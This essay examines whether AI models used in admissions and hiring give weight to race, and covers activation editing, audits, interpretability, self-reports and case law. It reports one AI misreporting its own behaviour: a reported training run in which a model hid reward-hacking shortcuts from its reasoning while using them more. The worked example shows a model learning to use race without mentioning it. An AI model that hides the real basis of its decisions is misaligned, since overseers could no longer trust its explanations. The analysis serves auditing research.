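Later stages of a network can compute more than weighted sums, so they may still recover group membership after the edit. Suppose the edit leaves a single number, *h*, which is 1 for half of the group, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone else. The average of *h* is 0 both inside and outside the group, so the linear probe fails. But a network can easily compute max(0, *h*) + max(0, −*h*), which is 1 for every group member and 0 for everyone else. Only experiments on a real model's activity can show whether the model does something similar. The edit can also remove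 useful information, such as an applicant's commitment to a club, if that information lies partly along the same line.

### Using race in training but not in use

Another way to prevent a proxy is to show the model race during training. Return to the invented pool in which 80% of the group and 10% of other applicants belong to a certain club. Suppose the old scores included 20 points for race and 5 points for the club, which the college values for its own sake. Three training methods would then give different results:

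| | Points for race | Points for the club | Group's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 20 | 5 | 23.5 |
| Delete race, then train | none | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| Train with race, then enter the same race for everyone | no difference | 5 | 3.5 |
| Train until scores are unrelated to race | none | 0 | 0 |

As before, a model trained without race gives the club 12.3 extra points, while a model trained with race can give it only the 5 points it earned. The college then enters the same race for every applicant, which removes the preference. Ho and Xiang discuss similar proposals to "zero out" the effect of race.

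In practice, this requires accurate records of race in the training files. Even then, a flexible network may attribute the preference partly to race and partly to the club, so some of it would remain after race is switched off. Switching race off can also make predictions less accurate when an attribute means different things for different groups. In Ho and Xiang's hiring example, with the figures invented earlier, entering "majority" for everyone would lower the prediction for a minority candidate with no elective courses from an accurate 65 points to 50.

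The last row of the table shows training against a protected attribute. Developers can add a penalty to the prediction error whenever the scores are related to race. In another version, a second model is trained to predict race from the first model's activity, and the first is penalized whenever the prediction is correct. If the penalty on scores works fully, the groups have equal average scores in the training files, but this does not guarantee a zero individual effect. Here the penalty takes the 5 points away from every club member, although the college had a good reason to award them.

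### The short-haired applicant

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticize methods that use a protected attribute in training to equalize results, then withhold it when the model makes decisions. They describe a hypothetical company that had always hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so the company hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

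A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates without seeing anyone's sex did so by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

The researchers found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. The program had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they introduced a bias by changing a quarter of women's admissions to rejections. They then trained a model with a penalty meant to reduce the gap. The rest of each file predicted sex only weakly, but the penalty still changed 43 decisions in the test files from admission to rejection. Five of those 43 applicants were women whose files resembled men's, while many of the applicants who gained were men whose files resembled women's.

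*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains how this can happen through an applicant's choice of field. The model can raise women's admission rate by favoring human–computer interaction, which more women have chosen, over machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is then at a disadvantage because her choice is less typical for women.

Defenders of these methods point out that the finished model treats two identical files identically, whatever the applicants' sex or race. Lipton and colleagues show why this may not be enough. If the rest of the file predicts group membership perfectly, a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce any rule that uses membership directly. If the file predicts it only partly, the model rewards people for resembling the group, and some actual members are worse off.

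Their preferred alternative is to set a separate cutoff for each group. In the master's data, the penalty raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than one percentage point of additional error, while preserving the ranking within each sex. Separate cutoffs work best statistically, but they are also the method that the 2023 ruling most plainly forbids, because a college that set one for each race would be openly giving race a weight.

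The hair example is a serious objection to forcing equal results, but not to switching an attribute off after training. If the company had trained a model with sex included, work experience would have explained the old decisions, and neither sex nor hair would have earned points. Entering the same sex for everyone would have changed nothing, so the gap in hiring would have remained. This method is therefore useful only for removing a preference, not for producing equal results.

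This method is legally uncertain. Ho and Xiang note that training-only methods look more race-neutral than using race directly, but can still amount to treating people differently by race. Fagan considers it hard, and probably impossible, for colleges to lawfully include race in a decision tool for any purpose. That argument applies most clearly when the tool's output depends on the applicant's race, which it no longer does once everyone has the same entry for race. A plaintiff could still object that the college used earlier applicants' race to set the weights.

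A college could avoid that objection by training the model without race and using its records of applicants' race only to audit the result. But if the audit found that the model gave club membership 12.3 extra points, subtracting them would again use data about race to set a weight.

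## Can researchers find the weight inside a neural network?

Anyone who can run a model can measure how its scores change when a file changes. Researchers who can also read and alter a network's internal activity can look for where a racial preference arises and try to remove it. A network may contain information about race without ever using it, so finding that information does not prove a preference.

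### One file, three methods

Suppose a model gives 66.5 points to an applicant whose only racial signal is the line "Black Student Union, member, grades 10–12". In a counterfactual audit, an auditor changes only that line, to "Korean Student Association, member, grades 10–12", and the score falls to 61.5. Without looking inside the network, the auditor has shown that the change lowers the score by five points, but can't tell from this whether the model inferred the applicant's race or scored the clubs differently for another reason.

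An audit also tests only the signals the auditor thinks to change. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymized résumés designed for Singapore. The models could still infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke and sex from hobbies and activities. Résumés with Chinese or white male associations did systematically better than those with Malay or Indian female ones.

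Researchers can instead use a probe to look for race in the network's activity. Real activity at one stage is a list of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose black applicants' files average (4, 5) at some stage and other files average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which scaled to length 1 gives the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8). A file's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The two averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4, with a midpoint of 3.9. The Black Student Union file has activity (5, 3), which puts it at 5.4, so a probe that uses the midpoint as its cutoff will label the applicant black.

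Whether that information affects the score depends on the later stages. Let the version with the Korean club have activity (2, −1), and compare two networks:

- Network 1: score = 60 + first number + ½ × second number
- Network 2: score = 60 + 4 × first number − 3 × second number

Network 1 gives the two versions 66.5 and 61.5, while Network 2 gives both 71. The probe works equally well on either network, but only Network 1 gives the information any weight. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) describes a study that trained a model to score student essays and then checked whether the model's activity could predict the writers' demographics. Likewise, a successful prediction would not show that the grades depended on demographics.

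To test use, a researcher has to intervene. One way is a variant of the erasure described earlier, which moves every file to the midpoint *m* of the race direction instead of to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *m*)*u*

Here *h* is the file's activity and *h* · *u* is its position along the direction. Both versions of the file become (4.1, 1.8). Network 1 now gives each of them 65 points, so the gap disappears, while Network 2 still gives each 71. Moving both versions to zero would also close the gap in Network 1, but it would lower both scores to 61.1 because zero lies below both groups' averages.

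Researchers can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a dictionary of thousands. People or software then label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. Developers can also train a model to describe its own features, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Turning a feature up or off and rerunning the file shows whether the feature affects the answer, but not whether its label is right.

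### A bias that appears in realistic files

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) audited and edited language models that screened job applicants. They took real résumés from information technology workers, added names associated with black or white men or women, and asked the models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a short prompt, the instructions kept interview rates nearly equal across groups.

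The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, copied from its careers page, to the prompt. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B selected black applicants for interviews at a rate 11 percentage points higher than white applicants with the same résumés. The gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 6 and 9 points. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points, and they consistently favored black over white applicants and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

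A college therefore can't rely on an instruction to ignore race, or on an audit that uses short invented profiles. It would have to test complete files with the exact prompt it planned to use.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four models whose internal activity they could access. They estimated race and sex directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, then moved the activity to the midpoint at every layer and text position. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B, the largest drop. When they instead set the race and sex components to zero, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers.

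The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. The researchers added membership in the alumni network of a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or of Georgetown or Emory. The models favored applicants from the historically black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced the gap even though its directions came from other files. Karvonen and Marks consider this their best evidence that the models were inferring race, but they acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the race direction could also carry some of that information.

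A gap of one or two points may satisfy an engineer, but the 2023 ruling allows race as such no weight at all.

### Editing an admissions decision

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested admissions directly, though with small models and very short files. Each invented applicant had a grade average, a count of activities, a count of strong recommendation letters, and a name suggesting that the applicant was Asian, black, Latino or white. In one test, Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with black names.

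The researchers searched for a set of directions that controlled the decision, instead of averaging two groups' activity. They took the model's activity for two applicants and copied the part along the candidate directions from one to the other. They then adjusted the directions to make this copying affect the decision in the same way as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma's admissions decisions, copying had the same effect as swapping names in up to 85% of test cases. Because the search was for directions that change decisions, this is evidence that the model uses information about race, not merely that it contains it. But the best set had 500 of a possible 2,048 directions, so it could also carry much information unrelated to race.

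For each set of qualifications, the researchers also recorded how much the decision varied across the four races. Their score for this variation implies that race-associated names changed the outcome for between 27% and 31% of profiles. Replacing each applicant's race information with the average over all races cut the score by 57%. Some of the variation may have come from individual names, since two names associated with the same race could also get different decisions.

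The edit failed when the researchers presented the same facts as a bulleted list. In that format, it cut the average admission rate from 41% to under 4%. A model that rejects nearly everyone shows little bias, so a lower bias score is meaningful only if the model still makes sensible decisions.

The direction of the bias also depended on how the file conveyed race. When the researchers replaced the name with a sentence stating the applicant's race, Gemma admitted 19% of white applicants, compared with 57% of black and 71% of Latino applicants. An audit that used names would have found the opposite preference in the same model.

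### Equal decisions, unequal activity

A model can also pass an audit while its internal activity still differs by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was black- or white-associated. The model approved 27.1% of applications with black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer before nearly vanishing in the last one.

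The researchers then took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and pushed the model's activity on them in the "black" direction. When they added 40 times the average difference in certain middle layers, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing denied applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals. Another model, Qwen2.5, was instead most sensitive when the researchers pushed applications with black-associated names.

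Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. That is a reasonable warning about what might happen if someone retrains the model or changes its prompt, but it is too strong as a claim about the decisions the model actually made. Forty times the usual difference is a very large change, and the usual difference had almost no effect in the 1,500 pairs. As a control, the researchers also multiplied differences between names of the same race by forty, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller to begin with, so the resulting change was smaller too.

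Under the 2023 ruling, a model in this state resembles an admissions reader who knows an applicant's race but gives no credit for it. Knowing the applicant's race is lawful, and a plaintiff would need evidence that this knowledge changed a decision.

Unequal activity matters more if it affects a judgment the model later uses. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) estimated an "expertise" direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." Pushing Gemma-2 2B's representations of résumés along this direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. Stating a user's income shifted the model's estimate of that user's expertise. Fuentes and Mueller report in their abstract that race and sex can also shift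 the estimate, but in the caption to their main results they report no significant difference for either. If race did lower the estimate, the effect would resemble that of a biased personal rating at Harvard, which could change some decisions even if other parts of the process kept overall admission rates equal.

### What a "race" feature contains

A feature that responds to race can also respond to other things. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), Ahsan and Wallace searched two Gemma-2 models for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was black or white. Only 4.3% of the patients' notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

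When the researchers turned up the feature and asked the models whether a patient might become belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

Switching the feature off had much less effect on realistic tasks. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were black, and switching the feature off reduced the share to 46%. But when the models assessed real patient notes, switching off several race-related features changed the balance between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many features in complicated notes and mixed with medical information. Tripathy and Buckmann failed to isolate a race feature with sparse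 autoencoders, although their pushes had changed decisions.

Labels can also mislead. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

When a model reads a college application, a feature labeled "black applicant" might respond to ancestry, dialect, a neighborhood, a church or an experience of racism, and renaming it wouldn't settle what it represents. Switching the feature off could take credit away from the applicant who campaigned for a complaints procedure, while leaving it on could preserve a forbidden preference.

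### Several explanations for one network

Even an explanation that fits a network perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A person could describe this rule as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps.

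Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that could do the task alone, with an average of 536 valid ways to interpret each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. Widening the network's two middle layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. They found the same problem in a somewhat larger image classifier, where 3,209 parts of the final layers could each do those layers' work. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently.

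If a college claims that its model "rewarded persistence, not race", its expert and the plaintiff's expert might each produce a different internal explanation that matches every score. A court would then need further experiments to choose between them. Researchers can still show that changing a race entry changes a score, because that finding doesn't require an explanation of the steps in between.

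### Models built from named concepts

Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the network named parts before they train it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which presents Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Software first labeled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The developers then put a module just before the model's final step, so that it rebuilds the activity as

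activity = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The final step only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so the score for any output word is an exact sum of the three parts. If a college used such a model, the score for "admit" might consist of 1.8 for leadership, 1.2 for persistence, 0.9 for unnamed concepts and 0.1 for the remainder. Removing persistence at this point would lower the score by 1.2. The model was also trained on text with missing words, so an auditor could blank out the Black Student Union line without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

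Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. A developer can therefore make a model interpretable without losing much performance.

The guarantee covers only the sum, so the arithmetic can be exact even when a part's label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The training discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but this doesn't prevent race from entering a named concept such as leadership. The earlier layers, which compute how much leadership a file shows, are as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

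An auditor could at least test each concept separately. If changing the Black Student Union line to the Korean one lowered the contribution of "leadership", the auditor would know where to look for the bias, which they could not learn from a single overall score.

### Testing credit for an account of discrimination

The hardest case legally is that of the applicant who wrote about racial slurs and her campaign for a complaints procedure, because a college may credit her persistence but not her race. Changing her stated race or deleting the episode does not separate the effect of her persistence from that of her race. A better test would use matched essays that vary the race, the obstacle and the applicant's response one at a time.

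Each set would start with the same campaign. The applicant's classmates use racial slurs in some versions and mock a disability in others. A neutral sentence elsewhere either includes the applicant's race or omits it. In another version, her older sister runs the campaign, which keeps most of the words but removes the evidence of the applicant's own persistence. The scores below are invented.

| Versions compared | Scores | If the scores differ | If they are equal |
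|---|---|---|---|
| Disability story, with or without a sentence revealing that the applicant is black | 84, 80 | Race has weight even when it is irrelevant to the story | Revealing race earns nothing in this kind of story |
| Slurs against a black applicant or a Korean American one | 85, 81 | The same account earns different credit depending on race | The credit doesn't depend on which of these races the applicant is |
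| Black applicant facing slurs or mockery of a disability | 85, 84 | The subject has its own value, perhaps because one obstacle seems harder | Accounts of racism earn no extra credit |
| Black applicant facing slurs, who campaigns herself or whose sister does | 85, 77 | The applicant's own actions earn credit | The model may be rewarding the topic or the vocabulary |

Without the intermediate versions, an auditor would see only that the slur essay scored 85 and the disability essay, with no race stated, scored 80. The college could then explain the five-point gap as credit for overcoming a harder obstacle, even though four of those points come from adding one irrelevant sentence that reveals the applicant is black.

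One set of essays would prove little, because small changes in wording can also move a score. Suppose the difference between two versions varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 400 sets, the standard error of the average difference is 6/√400, or 0.3 points, so an average difference of one point would be easy to detect. The auditor should also reword essays without changing any facts, to measure the effect of wording alone. If revealing race moves individual scores up and down by more than rewording does, the model may favor a race in some essays and disfavor it in others, even if the average difference is zero. The auditor should put the essays in complete, realistic applications, since Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic detail.

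Researchers with access to the network could then try to separate the two kinds of credit inside it. They would estimate a race direction by comparing the disability stories with and without the sentence that reveals race, move the network's activity to the midpoint along that direction, and score every version again.

- If both four-point racial gaps close and the applicant still earns eight points for campaigning herself, the edit has separated race from persistence in these essays.
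- If the credit for campaigning falls too, the race direction also carries something the college may lawfully value.
- If the gap closes in the disability stories but not between the black and Korean American applicants who faced slurs, the model is getting information about race from the account of racism in some other way.

A college that kept the edit would be using information about race to change a weight, though that information would come from invented essays, not from applicants' records.

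The one-point difference between the slurs and the mockery would remain in dispute. It could be lawful credit for a harder struggle or an unlawful reward for writing about race. To decide which, someone would have to judge how hard each struggle was.

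## Can a model report its own weights truthfully?

An auditor can measure an attribute weight by changing application files or by editing a network's activity, but both methods take time and skill. If a language model reads the applications, a college could more easily ask it how much grades or race counted. When psychologists asked human judges how much each factor counted, the judges' answers often differed from the weights that best fitted their decisions. To check a model's answer, a researcher likewise needs to know its weights from another source.

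### Weights that only the researchers knew

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by setting the weights themselves. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. An agent called Macbeth chose between condos, and one called Thor chose between refrigerators. Each agent always compared two options on the same five numerical attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

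The agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum. In an invented example, Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. Condo A exceeds condo B by 0.5 of the possible range in floor area and by 0.8 of the possible range in ceiling height. If the condos are otherwise equal, A leads by 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.8 = 8 points, so Macbeth chooses A.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices, 50 for each agent. The training text contained the options and the choices but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for every agent, and the researchers used policy capturing, with the model as the judge, to estimate the weights it was using by fitting a logistic regression to those choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model to consider a choice for an agent and state only how heavily it weighted each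 attribute. They asked ten times per agent and averaged the answers.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the original models and weights in use after fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models couldn't have done this by guessing what most people like, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. They also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. Fine-tuning did not instill the random weights perfectly, so some ordinary taste may have survived in both the choices and the reports. But if that explained the match, the original models' reports would have matched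 too, and they barely did.

To improve the reports, the researchers trained the models on correct answers for 50 agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The training also improved reports about 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had instilled, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choices and the reports.

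The highest correlation anyone has found for people is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues, so the trained models came close to human performance. But many individual reports would still be wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that about three reports in ten have the wrong sign, so the model reports favoring something it actually counts against an option. At 0.75, about one in five would. (Some of the mismatch may come from the estimates, since 50 choices are not many for measuring five weights.)

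A correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight would score a perfect 1. Because this correlation covers 500 attributes, a single false report would hardly change it, but in an admissions lawsuit the report about race might be the only one that mattered.

The experiment was much simpler than admissions. Each option was a list of five numbers, with no essays, and race was not among the attributes. In the agents' rules, the weight on one attribute never depended on the others, so the experiment did not test whether a model can report that hardship counts for more in one file than in another. Developers also train commercial models to avoid discrimination, so a model might report a weight of zero for race because zero is the acceptable answer. The models had no similar reason to misreport a preference about ceiling height.

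Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the models produced their reports. The models may have drawn on the weights they were using, or fine-tuning may have separately taught them to make certain choices and to give matching descriptions of themselves. In the second case, if a college later retrained its model to remove a racial preference, the model might stop reporting the preference but still act on it.

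A college that wanted to train its model to report its weights accurately would also need correct answers to train on. Plunkett and colleagues had them because they had invented the weights, but a college would have to measure its model's weights first. If it trained the model to report zero for race, the model would learn to do so whatever weight it actually gave race.

### Asking what one change would do

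Correct answers can also come from experiments. Li and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed, which it did about half the time. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results.

The copy predicted the result correctly, including the new answer, 83.4% of the time. A Llama model of about the same size, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time. This suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that another model lacks. But Qwen could not use that information without training. The untrained version was right only 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that the hint would matter.

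This kind of question suits admissions better than a request for weights. A college could ask, "Would you still have recommended this applicant if the Black Student Union line were missing?" The answer concerns one file, so it can reflect interactions among the file's parts. But the hint was a short line at the end of every question, while information about race may be spread through an essay.

Li and colleagues also left the original model unchanged and trained only the copy, so a college that followed their method would have one model making recommendations and another explaining them. An auditor could learn the effect of one line by deleting it and rerunning the first model, which would take about as much computation as asking the second and wouldn't depend on a prediction. Li and colleagues write that self-reports "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes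 scenarios".

### Reasons that leave out race

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a college might keep that text as a record of why it admitted someone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested whether such reasoning names the factors that affect decisions. The researchers gave seven models 1,500 invented university applications, as well as job and loan applications. Software produced two versions of each file that were meant to differ in only one attribute. The researchers called an influence unmentioned if it significantly shifted decisions in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs whose two versions got different decisions.

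In admissions, four models favored applicants with minority-associated names over those with white-sounding names, usually without citing race. The gap was 2.9 percentage points in GPT-4.1, 4.6 in Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.7 and 5.8 in two versions of Gemma 3.

With effects this small, most of the written explanations could still be accurate about race. If changing the name would not have changed the decision, the model was right to leave race out of its reasons, so the researchers looked for mentions of race only in pairs with different decisions. Even in those pairs, incidental changes in wording may have caused some of the differences, so the evidence is stronger for the whole set of files than for any one applicant.

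When a model's explanation leaves out a factor that affected its decision, the omission can be impossible to notice from a single file. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio disqualifying in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other. Each explanation cited a real fact about the applicant, so a loan officer who read only one explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

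Mentioning race also doesn't show that race affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes treated an applicant's background as a point in their favor ("adds diversity value"), but in loan decisions it noted demographic facts and called them irrelevant. If a college's model wrote a comment like the one about diversity, the college would have an apparently unlawful reason in its records, whether or not race had changed the decision.

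An auditor could instead compare the wording of explanations for matched applicants. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) did this for hiring with five models. The models described female versions of a résumé in warmer terms and male versions with more words that suggest drive, such as "strong". Differences by race were inconsistent. The method might reveal that a model treats men and women differently but miss a racial preference.

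### Penalizing the mention

A college worried about such comments might train its model never to write about race. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google described the effects of a small training run that put similar pressure directly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run concerned "reward hacking", which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

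*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

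Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline.

The same thing could happen to a model trained to imitate decisions from before 2023. Suppose it earns 1 point for each decision it predicts correctly and loses half a point whenever its reasoning mentions race. In a set of borderline files, it predicts 80% of decisions correctly without using race and 83% with it.

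| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uses race and mentions it | 0.33 |
| Does not use race | 0.80 |
| Uses race without mentioning it | 0.83 |

Training pushes the model toward the highest score, which here comes from using race without mentioning it. The penalty stops the model from mentioning race, but using race still helps it match the old decisions. If the college trained the model on decisions in which race had no weight, using race would no longer raise its score, and there would be no preference for the penalty to hide.

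Such a penalty would also suppress lawful reasons. In the case of the applicant who campaigned for a complaints procedure after classmates used racial slurs, the model would be penalized for explaining what she had overcome.

The run involved shortcuts rather than race, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the parallel is inexact. But the run shows that a model can mention a practice less while doing it more. If race disappeared from the explanations given by a college's model, that would therefore not prove that the model had stopped giving race weight.

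### What a report adds to an audit

A report's value depends on how often models with and without a racial preference would give the same answer. Suppose an auditor examines 200 models, half of which give race some weight. If 90 of those 100 report a weight of zero, and so do 98 of the other 100, then 90 of the 188 reports of zero are wrong. A report of zero therefore lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that a model gives race weight only from 50% to 48%. But of the 12 models that report some weight for race, 10 actually give it weight, so such a report is a good reason to investigate.

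These rates are invented, but a college could estimate real ones. It could fine-tune copies of its model on made-up applications with a known weight for race, as Plunkett and colleagues did with condos, and count how often the copies reported that weight. It would also have to train some of the copies not to discuss race, since that training could make a report of zero less reliable.

A counterfactual audit doesn't rely on the model to report its biases. In one test, *Biases in the Blind Spot* instructed a Gemma model to secretly apply 40 different biases, and its method identified 34 of them. It missed the other six because the software that checked the model's reasoning misclassified ordinary financial terms as open mentions of the bias.

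A model's report can also suggest attributes that nobody thought to audit. If the model reports giving points for a neighborhood or sport, the auditor can make new pairs of files to test that attribute. If the audit finds that race adds four points and the model reports zero, the auditor should believe the audit and trust the model's other denials less.

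## Would a court accept a learned model as individualized consideration?

No court appears to have decided whether a trained model can give college applicants individualized consideration. The nearest precedents concern committees, point systems and other written rules. A college defending its model would therefore have to argue by analogy, most likely to *Grutter*, the 2003 case that allowed Michigan's law school to keep its unquantified preference for minority applicants.

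### The argument from *Grutter*

The argument has four premises:

1. The model reads the whole file.
2. No attribute has a fixed value in the model.
3. The effect of each attribute depends on its context.
4. *Grutter* required nothing more.

It is easiest to test these premises by imagining a lawsuit in 2010, when a college could still lawfully give race some weight.

Early systems did not consider the whole file. GRADE, the Texas computer science department's model, reduced recommendation letters to word counts. A current language model can read every page, but it may not use what it reads, just as GRADE gave most of its inputs no weight. A judge could ask for a test, such as changing a fact in a teacher's letter across many files to see whether any scores change.

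People can also look beyond the file. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate* describes software that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In answer to a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A language model could read that fact in a sentence, even if the form had no box for it. But it could not call a school to ask why a term is missing from a transcript unless the college let it make inquiries.

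Whether a learned model gives group membership a fixed value depends on the type of model. A logistic regression without interactions adds the same amount to every group member's log-odds, just as Michigan's index added the same number of points to every group member's score. Decision trees and neural networks can vary the amount from one member to another.

A college could not rely on the weaker claim that race is only one factor among many. As Ho and Xiang pointed out, that was also true of Michigan's index, and the defense would permit almost any use of race in a model with many inputs. But a model differs from Michigan's index if the weight it gives race really varies.

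The bonus a model gives for minority status has to vary with something relevant about the applicant. Suppose the 2010 model's bonus averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points across applicants. The college retrains the model on random resamples of the same old files and finds that any one applicant's bonus varies between versions with a standard deviation of 5 points. If these training errors are independent, they account for 25 of the total variance of 36. The remaining 11, or 31%, reflects stable differences between applicants, and the college would then have to show that those differences depend on facts such as leadership or hardship.

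Context also included the rest of the class, as in Justice Powell's example of applicants A and B. A model that scores each file separately cannot consider the rest of the class. A college could add the current makeup of the class as an input, but the model would then need to be trained on past files that recorded it.

*Grutter* could require a result, that the value of race vary with the applicant, or a procedure, that a person read each file and think about it. Nobody had to choose between these interpretations in 2003, because people read the files at the law school. Ho and Xiang take the procedural interpretation seriously, writing that individualized consideration may rule out algorithmic decisions altogether and, in the extreme, may imply a "right to a human decision".

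Salib and Krishnamurthi criticize the Michigan cases in *The Goose and the Gander*, arguing that the law school won because it left no record of why it admitted any particular applicant. They argue that under these precedents an admissions director could not safely use race even as a consistent tiebreaker between identical applications. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld a University of Texas program in which race was "a factor of a factor of a factor". Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, note that colleges became more opaque in response to the cases. Software developers who followed the same precedents naively would hide how they used race or avoid using it, although avoiding it can make bias harder to find and correct.

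A neural network fits this reading less well than it might seem, because its decisions are easier to examine than a committee's. Ho and Xiang discuss the theory that secrecy limits racial resentment because rejected applicants cannot tell whether they would have been admitted without the policy, but an auditor with access to the model could tell each of them.

The procedural reading fits the opinions best. The majority in *Gratz* objected that individual review was the exception, and O'Connor objected to values set before anyone had read the applicant's file. In *Grutter* the Court relied on what officials said they did, without measuring how much the value of race varied. A court in 2010 would probably have rejected a model that gave weight to race and made admissions decisions by itself, even if its weights varied sensibly.

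### Can a fixed rule treat anyone as an individual?

O'Connor's objection seems to apply to every trained model, because training sets the function before the next applicant applies. But a rule can be fixed in advance without treating everyone alike. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a college could in principle consider each one and give it its own score. Attending a rural school might then add nine points when combined with some attributes and nothing when combined with others.

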